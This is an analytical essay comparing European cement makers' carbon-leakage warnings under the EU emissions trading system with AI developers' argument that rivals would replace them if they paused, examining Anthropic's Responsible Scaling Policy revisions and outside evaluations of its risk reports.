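Ehrenstein and Neyland interviewed officials, economists, campaigners and lobbyists in 2016 and 2017. They report that by the mid-2010s even industry lobbyists tended to accept that no one had observed leakage. The lobbyists began to talk about investment leakage instead. A representative of BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, described it as companies gradually spending less on building and maintaining capacity. The federation's evidence was a survey in which most executives expected permit prices to rise and to harm their investment in Europe.

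A survey like this is weak evidence because the executives knew what their answers were for. It is also hard to refute because it concerns decisions they had not yet made. The argument still has some support, since the clearest signs of leakage concern investment. However, the German companies that moved had far less capital invested in plant than cement makers do.

The cement executive also made a forecast, saying that without protection his company might have to close all its European plants in 2020. He said China had 600 million tonnes of spare cement capacity and that cheap Chinese steel had already hurt European mills. The protection continued, so his forecast, like McKinsey's and BCG's, cannot be checked.

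Ehrenstein and Neyland conclude that researchers can neither establish the threat nor dismiss it. One reason is that it always concerns an event that has not happened yet. Another is that politicians never regard an economy as competitive enough, so a warning about competitiveness works even without proof. Their conclusion fits the claim that full auctioning would destroy the industry, but not the narrower claim that companies were leaving because of the ETS as it then operated. Researchers could test the narrower claim, and they found no sign of such departures in cement up to 2012.

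The evidence had little effect on the next set of rules. In 2015 the Commission proposed sorting sectors into four levels of risk and reserving full protection for the highest. Ehrenstein and Neyland report that in February 2017 the European Parliament voted to return to a simple division between sectors at risk and the rest. An environmental group blamed the German steel industry, which had written to an influential member of the Parliament five days earlier and formed an alliance with trade unions. The final law for 2021–2030 combined the cost and trade tests into one, so high trade alone no longer qualifies a sector. Sectors that fail the combined test can still apply by other routes.

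### The dispute over free permits in 2026

The average permit price in 2025 was more than twice the €35 at which Cembureau's 2008 scenario had expected cement production to end, but the full auctioning that the scenario also assumed has not happened. Global Cement's *CO2 credits could account for 12-15% of EU cement producers' costs* reports a later Cembureau calculation that permits at €90 would make up 12–15% of an average plant's production costs. The figure presumably allows for free permits, because a company that had to buy them all would pay about €72 for each tonne of clinker.

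The argument in 2026 began with the benchmarks used to calculate free permits, which the Commission had to update for 2026–2030 to reflect cleaner technology. López Hernández calculates that free allocation would fall by more than 16% on average compared with 2021. The largest cuts, of 34%, were to the heat and fuel benchmarks. These apply to products without their own benchmark, and plants receive permits under them for each terajoule of energy they use.

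In February energy-intensive industries asked the Commission to suspend the reductions. Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania wanted to freeze the old values, while France, Germany, Spain and Estonia objected to the new heat and fuel benchmarks. Member states still approved the update on 15 June, with 17 in favour, five against and five abstaining. Makuch (2026) reports in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* that the Commission had won their support by promising more free permits in its coming reform. The Commission adopted the new values on 29 June.

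The Commission kept its promise on 17 July with two proposals. One would raise the heat and fuel benchmarks it had just cut. According to the official summary in the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), this would release about 80 million more free permits by 2030 to address certain industries' concerns and further protect against leakage. S&P Global (2026) valued the permits at €6 billion.

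The other proposal would change the system after 2030. The summary in the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026) says free allocation would continue, but only for companies that plan and carry out investments in cutting emissions in the EU. From 2031 they would have to invest as much as their free permits are worth, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS*, a law firm's briefing. ICAP adds that companies moving their operations out of the EU would have to return permits. In 2008, by contrast, cement makers could threaten to leave and still collect their free permits whether or not they invested.

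The Commission has proposed letting industries covered by the border charge, including cement and steel, keep some free permits until 2038 instead of 2034. From 2028 they would also get back 15% of the permits that the phase-out takes away, which would raise the share of their allocation that they keep in 2030 from 51.5% under current law to about 59%. The Commission also wants the overall cap to fall more slowly, by 3.7% a year in 2031–2035 and 1.7% a year in 2036–2040, compared with 4.4% a year from 2028 under current law, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

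The case for free permits has changed as well. Peter Liese, who leads the European Parliament's work on the reform, published a draft in September that also increases free allocation. According to Neder's critical assessment for Sandbag, *EU ETS amendments* (2026), Liese argued that industry needs the money to pay for cleaner production. A company can make this argument without claiming it would otherwise leave, so evidence about leakage does little to settle it.

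In October Italy and Czechia asked to pause the phase-out of free permits in the industries that the border charge protects, according to International Cement Review's *Italy and Czech Republic seek pause in free carbon allowance cuts* (2026). In November governments and Parliament provisionally agreed on about 121 million free permits. The agreement apparently concerns the heat and fuel benchmarks. If so, it gives industry about 50% more permits than the Commission proposed in July.

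## Why compensation for relocation risk rewards overstatement

A company that warns it may leave Europe knows its own plans, what a site abroad would cost and how high a carbon price it could bear. Officials know little of this. If they give the most relief to the companies most likely to leave, every company has a reason to exaggerate how likely it is to leave.

### How much an exaggeration is worth

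Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year and permits cost €30 a tonne, so its annual permit bill is €3 million. Officials ask each company how likely it is to leave without help, then give it free permits for that share of its emissions. A company with a 10% chance of leaving gets permits worth €300,000 a year if it reports 10%, and €2.4 million if it reports 80%. Since there is no penalty for exaggerating, every company does best by reporting 100%, whatever its real chance of leaving. Officials then cover every company's full permit bill and can't tell from the reports which companies would actually leave.

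The EU assessed relocation risk by applying formulas to whole sectors, rather than asking companies for their own estimates. Industries such as cement still had much the same incentive to overstate the risk, and they pressed for assumptions that made them look vulnerable.

Audits can remove the gain from exaggerating the risk of relocation if the fines are large enough. Suppose an auditor can discover a company's true chance of leaving, and a company caught exaggerating has to repay the excess relief and pay a fine. The smallest fine that removes the gain depends on how many companies officials audit.

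| Share of companies audited | Fine needed for each €1 of excess relief |
|---|---|
| 5% | €19 |
| 10% | €9 |
| 25% | €3 |
| 50% | €1 |

At a 10% audit rate, the fine for the company that reported 80% instead of 10% would have to be €18.9 million, over six times its annual permit bill.

If fines rise steeply with the size of the exaggeration, companies exaggerate moderately. Suppose the expected fine, allowing for the chance of getting caught, is €5 million × d², where d is the overstatement as a fraction (0.1 for 10 percentage points). After fines, a company then earns €250,000 by adding 10 points to the true figure, €450,000 by adding 30, and nothing by adding 60. Every company adds 30 points unless that would take it above 100%, so officials can subtract 30 points from most reports to recover the true figure. This works even if companies expect the deduction, because each extra point still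 brings the same extra relief.

A flat deduction from companies' claims of relocation risk is accurate only if they all exaggerate equally. If one company overstates its risk by 60 points and another reports honestly, subtracting 30 from both overpays the first and underpays the second. A standard discount on AI developers' replacement claims would have the same problem.

### Commitments that a bluffer would avoid

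Officials could also ignore relocation claims from any company that has not spent money on preparing to leave, for instance by buying land abroad. A company that intends to move would have bought the land anyway, while a bluffer wastes the money. This deters bluffing only if the purchase costs the bluffer more than the relief is worth, since a company that spends €1 million to gain €2.1 million a year still profits. The test also encourages companies to prepare for a move, which makes leaving easier.

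In 2026, the European Commission proposed making companies return their permits if they move. This would stop a company from taking the relief and leaving anyway. It would not discourage bluffing, because a company that always meant to stay would not have to return its permits.

A regulator can also make the threat of relocation less credible over time. In the model in *Optimal incentive contracts to avert firm relocation*, a regulator offers a company strong incentives early on, and the company overinvests in equipment it cannot take with it, such as machinery for cutting emissions, which locks it into staying. The Commission's plan to make companies invest as much as their free permits are worth could work similarly, although companies that were going to invest anyway would meet this condition most easily.

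### Why the claim is hard to refute

In the example, auditors can discover a company's true chance of leaving. Real auditors can check emissions, energy bills and perhaps board papers, but they cannot observe what the company would have done without relief.

Suppose 100 companies each report an 80% chance of leaving, receive full relief, and 95 of them stay. If the reports were accurate, the relief prevented about 75 departures. If each company's true chance of leaving was 5%, it prevented none. The record is the same in both cases, and companies can credit the relief if they stay or say it was too small if they leave. Only withholding relief from some companies would produce evidence against a company's reported risk, and governments are least willing to withhold it from the companies that make the most alarming threats.

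American states and cities have a similar problem when they offer companies tax breaks to move in, expand or stay. Economists call the share of companies that would have decided differently without the incentive the "but for" percentage. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives* reports that Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 estimates and found that typical incentives changed 2–25% of location decisions. At those rates, a state that gives 100 companies $1 million each spends $4 million to $50 million for each decision it changes.

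Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, adds that many of the studies are biased towards finding a large effect. Better estimates would need data on how incentives changed in comparable areas. The percentages do show that a company can accept a payment to stay when it would have stayed anyway, but they do not carry over directly to the EU ETS, because moving a steelworks out of Europe is very different from choosing between Ohio and Indiana.

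### What managers told interviewers

Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, tried to measure the risk by talking to managers instead of industry associations. Between August and November 2009, their team interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing companies in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom, of which 446 were in the EU ETS. It had approached 1,451 companies, and 53% agreed to talk.

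The interviewers asked whether carbon pricing would force the company to outsource some of the site's production or close the site, assuming the company got no free permits. They scored the answer from 1 (no harm) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 meaning that at least 10% of production or jobs would move elsewhere.

The researchers took several precautions against strategic answers. Graduate students telephoned production sites rather than head offices and asked open questions in the manager's own language. The managers did not know that anyone would score their answers, and the interviewers knew only the company's contact details. A second person listened to some of the calls and scored them separately.

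The average score was 1.87 for all companies and 2.14 for those in the ETS. Scores were highest in glass, fuels, iron and steel, cement and other mineral products. No industry's average came close to the score for complete closure, and every country's average was below the score for moving 10% of production. These answers are far milder than the warnings cement associations had given about the same policy a year earlier.

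Some managers may still have exaggerated. The callers said they were studying how climate policy affected competitiveness, and the Commission did not publish its list of protected sectors until that December. A manager responsible for a company's permits would have known what was at stake. An earlier version of the study, *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2012), said that the data did not support the worry about overstatement, because the average reported risk was low. But the true risk could have been lower still. Plant managers may also not know what head office is planning, which could bias their answers in either direction.

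The researchers also checked the scores against other evidence. Managers who reported a high risk tended to have more competitors outside the EU and less ability to pass on costs. Employment data also gave some support. When energy prices at home rose by 10% relative to prices abroad, employment rose by about 0.46% in the less vulnerable sectors but only 0.27% in the more vulnerable ones. These checks suggest that the scores rank companies and sectors sensibly, but they would not detect exaggeration that raised every score by a similar amount.

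### What the official criteria missed

A companion article, *On the empirical content of carbon leakage criteria in the EU* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2014), compared the EU's carbon cost and trade criteria with the risk of leaving that companies in the ETS reported. Carbon costs correlated strongly with that risk, but overall trade did not. Most of the protected sectors had qualified because of trade.

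The trade test can overstate relocation risk, partly because it counts exports as well as imports. A watchmaker may export most of its output because it depends on skills found only in Switzerland, and its need for those skills also makes it unlikely to move. Trade with less developed countries was a better guide to relocation risk than total trade.

The criteria also ignored whether free permits would change a company's decision. Interviewers asked managers how their answer would differ if their company received free permits for 80% of its emissions, and for most companies it would not differ.

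Martin and colleagues therefore argue that free permits should go where they reduce the expected damage most, which is not always where the risk is highest. Suppose two plants each emit 100,000 tonnes, and a given number of permits would lower either plant A's chance of leaving from 60% to 58% or plant B's from 20% to 5%. Giving the permits to A would prevent an expected 2,000 tonnes of leakage. Giving them to B would prevent 15,000, so B should get them even though A is three times as likely to leave without them.

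As B receives more permits, each additional one usually has less effect. Officials should keep shifting permits between companies until this holds for every company that receives any:

Fall in the chance of leaving from one more permit × damage if the company leaves = λ

λ is the same for every company. A company gets no permits if even the first one would reduce the expected damage by less than λ. Damage can mean emissions, jobs or a weighted mix of the two.

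To apply the rule, the researchers converted the scores of 1 to 5 into 1%, 5%, 10%, 55% and 99% chances of leaving. They then compared the EU's rules for 2013–2020 with the best way of distributing the same number of free permits.

| | EU rules | Best allocation by sector | Best allocation by company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk (share of ETS employment) | 6.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Emissions at risk (share of ETS emissions) | 22.8% | 21.9% | 13.2% |

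The EU rules gave away permits for 52.3% of emissions. The researchers estimate that the best allocation would have kept the risk to emissions equally low with free permits for 13% of emissions, and the risk to jobs equally low with 1.6%. Allowing for sampling error raises these estimates to as much as 22.3% and 7.0%.

Published versions of the study differ on how much money governments could raise if they stopped protecting sectors with a lot of trade but low carbon costs and auctioned the permits this freed up. The 2012 working paper put this overcompensation at €6.7 billion a year. The next version, *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2013), estimated that the same reform would raise about €3 billion. The 2014 journal article supports the conclusion that the EU gave away more permits than it needed to, but it gives no figure in euros and so doesn't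 support the sums in the earlier versions.

The results also depend on how the researchers converted the scores into probabilities. They treated a manager who expected to move 10% of production as having a 10% chance of moving everything, which is a different event. They also assumed the jump from 10% to 55% between scores 3 and 4.

If officials adopted the rule, companies would learn to exaggerate the permits' effect on their decision instead, because relief would depend on the size of that effect. A company with a 10% chance of leaving either way would do best to report 55% without permits and 5% with them. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a survey used to allocate permits would need some way to make companies answer truthfully.

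They also tested formulas based on facts that are harder to manipulate. Allocating permits by past emissions and number of employees reduced the jobs at risk by 2.3 percentage points compared with the EU rules, but increased the emissions at risk by 3.9 points. None of their simple formulas did clearly better than the EU rules at preventing carbon leakage.

### Letting some companies leave

In *Carbon leakage*, Ahlvik and Liski (2017) designed a policy for a regulator who doesn't know what it would cost each company to move or to cut its emissions. They found that the best policy always allows some leakage.

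In a simplified example, ten companies each face a €3 million annual permit bill. Moving would cost the most mobile company the equivalent of €0.5 million a year, the next €1 million, and so on up to €5 million. A company leaves if its bill after relief is higher than its cost of moving, so without relief, five leave. If officials knew each company's moving cost, they could keep those five for €7.5 million a year. Officials don't know these costs, so all ten companies claim to be the most mobile, and officials have to offer them all the same relief.

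| Relief per company (€ million) | Companies that stay | Total relief (€ million) | Cost of keeping the last company, per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | €30 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | €40 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 12 | €50 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | €60 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 25 | €70 |

The last column assumes that each company emits 100,000 tonnes, all of which would move abroad if it left. If preventing a tonne of leakage is worth €55 to the public, officials should offer €1.5 million and let two companies go. Keeping everyone would cost another €13 million, most of which would go to companies that were staying anyway. Officials limit the gains from bluffing by being willing to let companies leave.

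Ahlvik and Liski also found that the threat of leakage can justify a higher carbon price, along with fixed payments to companies that stay. Suppose the price rises from €30 to €40 a tonne and each company gets an extra €1 million. A company that emits 100,000 tonnes and cannot cut them breaks even, because its permits cost €1 million more. One that can eliminate its emissions cheaply buys no permits, so it keeps the €1 million and has more reason to stay. This company's relocation would also do the most harm to the climate, because it would emit much less in Europe than abroad.

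They estimated the best policy for five major ETS sectors, using interview data from Martin and colleagues. Under that policy, the leakage rate would be between 3% and 24%, depending on the sector, and the sectors would still collect €7.6 billion in windfalls. Even a well-designed policy therefore overpays companies, because officials lack information that the companies have. This private information also means that the rule of equalising the effect of permits across companies no longer holds exactly.

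### Forecasts of regulatory costs in other fields

It is easier to check whether industry exaggerates regulatory compliance costs, because researchers can measure them afterwards. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys that compared forecast and actual costs. In all ten, forecasts were too high more often than too low. The table shows three of these surveys and the results for 25 rules from *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000).

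| Rules studied | Industry forecasts | Regulators' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Five US environmental rules from the 1970s | 4 too high | 3 too high |
| 12 environmental and workplace safety rules | 12 too high, 11 of them more than double | – |
| 40 US federal rules | – | 16 too high, 12 too low |
| 25 environmental and workplace safety rules | – | 12 too high, 6 too low |

Some of these errors had innocent causes. Forecasters often failed to anticipate cheaper technology, or estimated the cost of a strict draft rule that the government later softened. Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of total cost were often too high because the rules cut emissions by less than expected, which suggests that the benefits were also smaller than expected.

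Simpson, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argues that frequent overestimates do not prove bias. If nine rules cost $80 million each and a tenth costs $280 million, the average is $100 million. A forecaster who predicts $100 million every time is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. When Simpson compared regulators' cost forecasts with later estimates for 18 rules, the difference was consistent with no bias, but the individual forecasts were poor, ranging from about a fifth of the later estimate to 11 times that estimate.

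This defence is much less convincing for industry. If 11 of 12 equally large forecasts are double the actual cost, the twelfth rule would have to cost six and a half times its forecast for the errors to balance. In the survey of 12 rules, the twelfth forecast was too high as well. The sample is small, and researchers may prefer to study famous mistakes. But Simpson also cites a study of vehicle and fuel rules in which the EPA's forecasts were closer to actual price changes than industry's were.

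Another way to check a company's warning is to compare it with what the company tells its investors. In 1970 the president of Ford, Lee Iacocca, said the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles". In its annual report for that year, Ford said it had no doubt the industry would keep growing. Coleman (2017), in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?*, made this comparison for 36 public companies that commented on US renewable fuel rules between 2010 and 2013. Oil companies, which had to blend ethanol into their petrol, stressed the rules' economic danger in comments to the EPA but told shareholders that the rules would do little harm. Ethanol producers, which stood to benefit, gave the two audiences more consistent accounts.

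An inconsistency like this shows that a company either exaggerated to the regulator or withheld a risk from its investors, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone. The oil companies were also partly right about the fuel law. It would have required petrol to contain 25% ethanol by 2022, although ordinary cars could not run on blends above 10%. It also called for 500 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2012, but producers made none.

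## How AI developers use the replacement argument

AI developers usually make the replacement argument to explain why they are building something they consider dangerous, whereas cement companies warned of leakage to get free permits. The best-documented example from AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other developer had such a policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

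### Three forecasts in one argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument combines three premises, each with a counterpart in carbon leakage.

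| Premise | What it forecasts | Counterpart in carbon leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Others will build comparable systems | Substitution, measured by the replacement ratio R | Output leakage |
| Others will be less careful | How dangerous rivals' systems are compared with the ones they replace | Foreign emissions per tonne compared with EU emissions per tonne |
| A developer that stops loses its influence on safety | How much safer it makes the rest of the industry | Clean technology spreading to other countries |

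Only the first premise is a forecast of substitution. Multiplying R by the relative danger of the rivals' systems gives the share of the avoided risk that comes back, just as carbon leakage equals output leakage times relative emissions. If R is 60% and the rivals' systems are equally dangerous, abstaining removes 40% of the risk. If they are twice as dangerous, 120% of the avoided risk comes back, so abstaining increases the total risk.

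| R | How dangerous rivals' systems must be, relative to those they replace, for abstaining to raise the risk |
|---|---|
| 95% | More than 1.05 times |
| 80% | More than 1.25 times |
| 50% | More than 2 times |
| 20% | More than 5 times |

A developer who says that abstaining would raise the risk is therefore right only if R is close to 100% or the developer's rivals are much more careless.

Rivals can make a developer's restraint nearly pointless even if they do nothing to replace its work. In Anthropic's scenario the other developers carry on, which they might have done anyway. If foreign mills carry on as before, Europe's cut in CO2 still counts in full, because each tonne does about the same damage however many others there are. But an AI catastrophe may only need to happen once. Suppose a developer's system has a 10% chance of causing one, and each of four rivals' systems independently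 has the same chance. If the developer abstains, the overall chance of a catastrophe falls from 41% to 34%. If each rival's system has a 50% chance instead, the overall chance falls only from 94.4% to 93.8%, even though no rival has done more in response.

Anthropic calls reasoning of this kind "marginal risk analysis". It is easier to check than a claim about substitution, because an outsider can compare rivals' existing models and safeguards without guessing how those rivals would respond to a pause. But Anthropic's definition refers to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems, and calling those risks unavoidable is a forecast that neither regulation nor agreement will restrain the systems.

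The third premise could justify carrying on even if R were zero. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describing a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques and copy its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If Anthropic's models pose 10 units of risk and its rivals' models pose 90, but the rivals' models would pose 100 without Anthropic's example, then Anthropic's presence adds nothing to the total risk.

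Amodei also concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "accelerates the field". If so, some of what rivals do is a response to Anthropic and would slow down if Anthropic stopped, which would lower R and could make it negative. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the overall strategy, but the two effects oppose each other and he doesn't estimate either.

### From an emergency exception to the default

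The original proposal for these policies already included an exception for rivals' behaviour. It came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Karnofsky (2026) quotes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could continue if it thought that other developers' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

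Anthropic's exception was narrow at first and then grew, as Williams and Freund describe.

| Version | In force from | What would let Anthropic go ahead with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless "bad actor" likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Another developer passing a danger threshold, or about to pass it, without equivalent safeguards |
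| 3.0 | February 2026 | No trigger needed, because the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry |

The earlier policy put the exception in a footnote. The first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts the promise not to go ahead when it would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned.

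Anthropic's own account of the change exaggerates the contrast between the old policy and the new one. In version 3.0, it described the old policy as applying whether or not other developers did the same. But both earlier versions had exceptions that depended on what other developers did, so the commitments had always been conditional.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. It kept all its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. But the old policy would have required protection against hackers working for governments for more capable models, and Anthropic now only recommends this protection for the industry.

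Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, repeats the argument almost word for word. It also repeats an admission that the feared situation, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", though Anthropic considers it likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore rests on a forecast, and a vaguer one than the cement industry's. Cembureau named a permit price and a loss of output, whereas Anthropic does not estimate how much more its rivals would do or how much less careful they would be.

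An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic commits to delaying "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay to match competitors' safety measures if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind.

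Neither commitment applies if the evidence is missing or mixed. With four competitors, a single careless one is enough to cancel the second commitment. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, and to a significant extent even what their models can do. The commitments therefore depend on information that Anthropic expects to lack, and lacking it leaves Anthropic free to go ahead. The opposite default would require a delay unless there was clear evidence that a less careful rival was about to catch up.

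In notes on the April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, its commitment to delay now depends on what it can find out about its rivals.

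### The case for dropping the pause commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He argues that the old policy had become impossible to follow without a long pause. It implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models from government-backed hackers once they reached a certain level of capability, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models' use so severely that the effect would be similar.

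Karnofsky argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably have failed, because some companies not far behind would have treated it as an opportunity, and it would probably have helped them recruit staff and raise money. This is a forecast of a high R. He declines to name the companies and offers no evidence that an outsider could check.

Karnofsky thinks the pause would also have failed as a warning, because being unable to show that a risk is low is very different from being able to convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on evidence like this would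 look alarmist and others would not follow, which is also a forecast that R would not be negative.

Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause even if other developers did not, but he doubts anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding commitment. He also would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

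Karnofsky and his employer, Anthropic, describe the underlying problem differently. In its policy, Anthropic blames "a collective action problem", which usually means that each developer would prefer that everyone be careful, but none wants to be careful alone. Karnofsky says that he does not see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies would welcome the chance to overtake a rival that stopped. Developers could solve the problem if Anthropic's description is right, by agreeing on limits that each could verify. If Karnofsky is right, some of them would refuse, and only governments could restrain them.

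Karnofsky's most useful testimony is about the pressure inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very costly pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he was defending the company when he wrote this, so his admission of pressure is more credible than his defense of the calls.

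Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing Anthropic's options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception for rivals' behaviour when the time came, but that would have given it a perverse incentive to argue that its models added little to the total risk, even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and say why. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

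The perverse incentive is weaker under the new policy but remains. Anthropic no longer has to show that its marginal risk is small before it can go ahead. But if it reports that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, it must still explain why the benefits justify continuing, and a small marginal risk is the obvious explanation. The policy has some checks on this. Anthropic must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report, a decision normally made by the chief executive and one other officer.

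Williams and Freund object to the change because they expect it to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report that the risk is too high but deployment is justified will not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

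A developer's forecast that its rivals won't stop could help to make itself true. Suppose two developers would each pause if they were sure the other would. If each announces that it will carry on because the other won't stop, both carry on and both forecasts come true. Cement makers' warnings could not have had this effect, because foreign plants do not produce more cement just because a European company predicts they will.

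### Replaced by whom?

A replacement claim can be about one company or a whole country. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He does not specify who would abstain. If every developer in the democratic world stopped, Chinese companies would be the obvious ones to continue. If only Anthropic stopped, most of its customers and staff would presumably go to other American companies, which operate under the same laws and often have safety policies modelled on Anthropic's.

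R is likely to be higher when one company stops, because its closest competitors are well placed to take over. When a whole country stops, the replacement is likely to be more dangerous, at least from an American point of view. Combining the higher R from the first case with the greater danger from the second exaggerates the harm from abstaining in both cases. The table illustrates the size of the exaggeration with invented numbers.

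| Who stops | R | Relative danger of the replacement | Share of the avoided risk that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | 90% | 1.1 | 99% |
| All American companies | 50% | 1.5 | 75% |
| R from the first row, danger from the second | 90% | 1.5 | 135% |

Carbon forecasts differ in the same way, with much higher leakage for Denmark acting alone than for Europe as a whole.

Bauschard (2026) questions the claim about China in *The Race to What?*. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger that Amodei sees in a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Without answers, nobody can say how much more dangerous the replacement would be, so the second number in each row of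 the table remains a guess.

Lawmakers are likely to be receptive to the country version of the argument. Karnofsky has the impression from policy discussions that the people involved care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the AI industry down. Ehrenstein and Neyland found that cement companies benefited from a similar concern about competitiveness. However, Anthropic does not use this version to oppose all regulation. Amodei uses it to reject a halt to AI development, but he also asks for new laws in the same essays.

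### What an exaggeration would gain

Cement companies and AI developers have to convince different people, and they gain different things.

| | Cement companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to believe the claim | EU officials and politicians | The company's own leaders, staff and board, as well as the public and lawmakers |
| What they gain | Free permits | Freedom to keep building without breaking their own rules |
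| Who grants it | The EU | Mostly the company itself |
| Who can check | Economists with data on trade, output and emissions | Evaluators whom the company lets in, who see mainly its own models |

A cement company had to persuade officials, who could set their own permit price and trade tests. When an AI developer decides whether to pause, the people who judge the replacement claim work for the company that benefits from it. The company can gain without anyone lying if these people are a little too ready to believe that rivals are close behind and careless. Penalties for lying would not prevent this, because the mistaken belief is sincere.

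A long pause would also be very expensive for Anthropic. In October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic needs revenue from new models to meet those commitments. Unlike the value of free permits to industry, the $800 billion figure does not measure what the company gains from the replacement argument.

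Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic reports about itself. Anthropic gave METR access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This kind of check does not extend to the replacement claim, because an evaluator with access to Anthropic's data learns little about what OpenAI or Google would do if Anthropic paused.

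According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution, but it implies that rivals do not yet know everything that makes Anthropic's research fast. If Anthropic stopped and kept its methods secret, rivals would need time to discover them. R would then be well below 100% in the short run, whatever it might be over several years.

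### Signs that developers believe it

A company that only wanted an excuse to carry on would have little reason to ask for limits on itself. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

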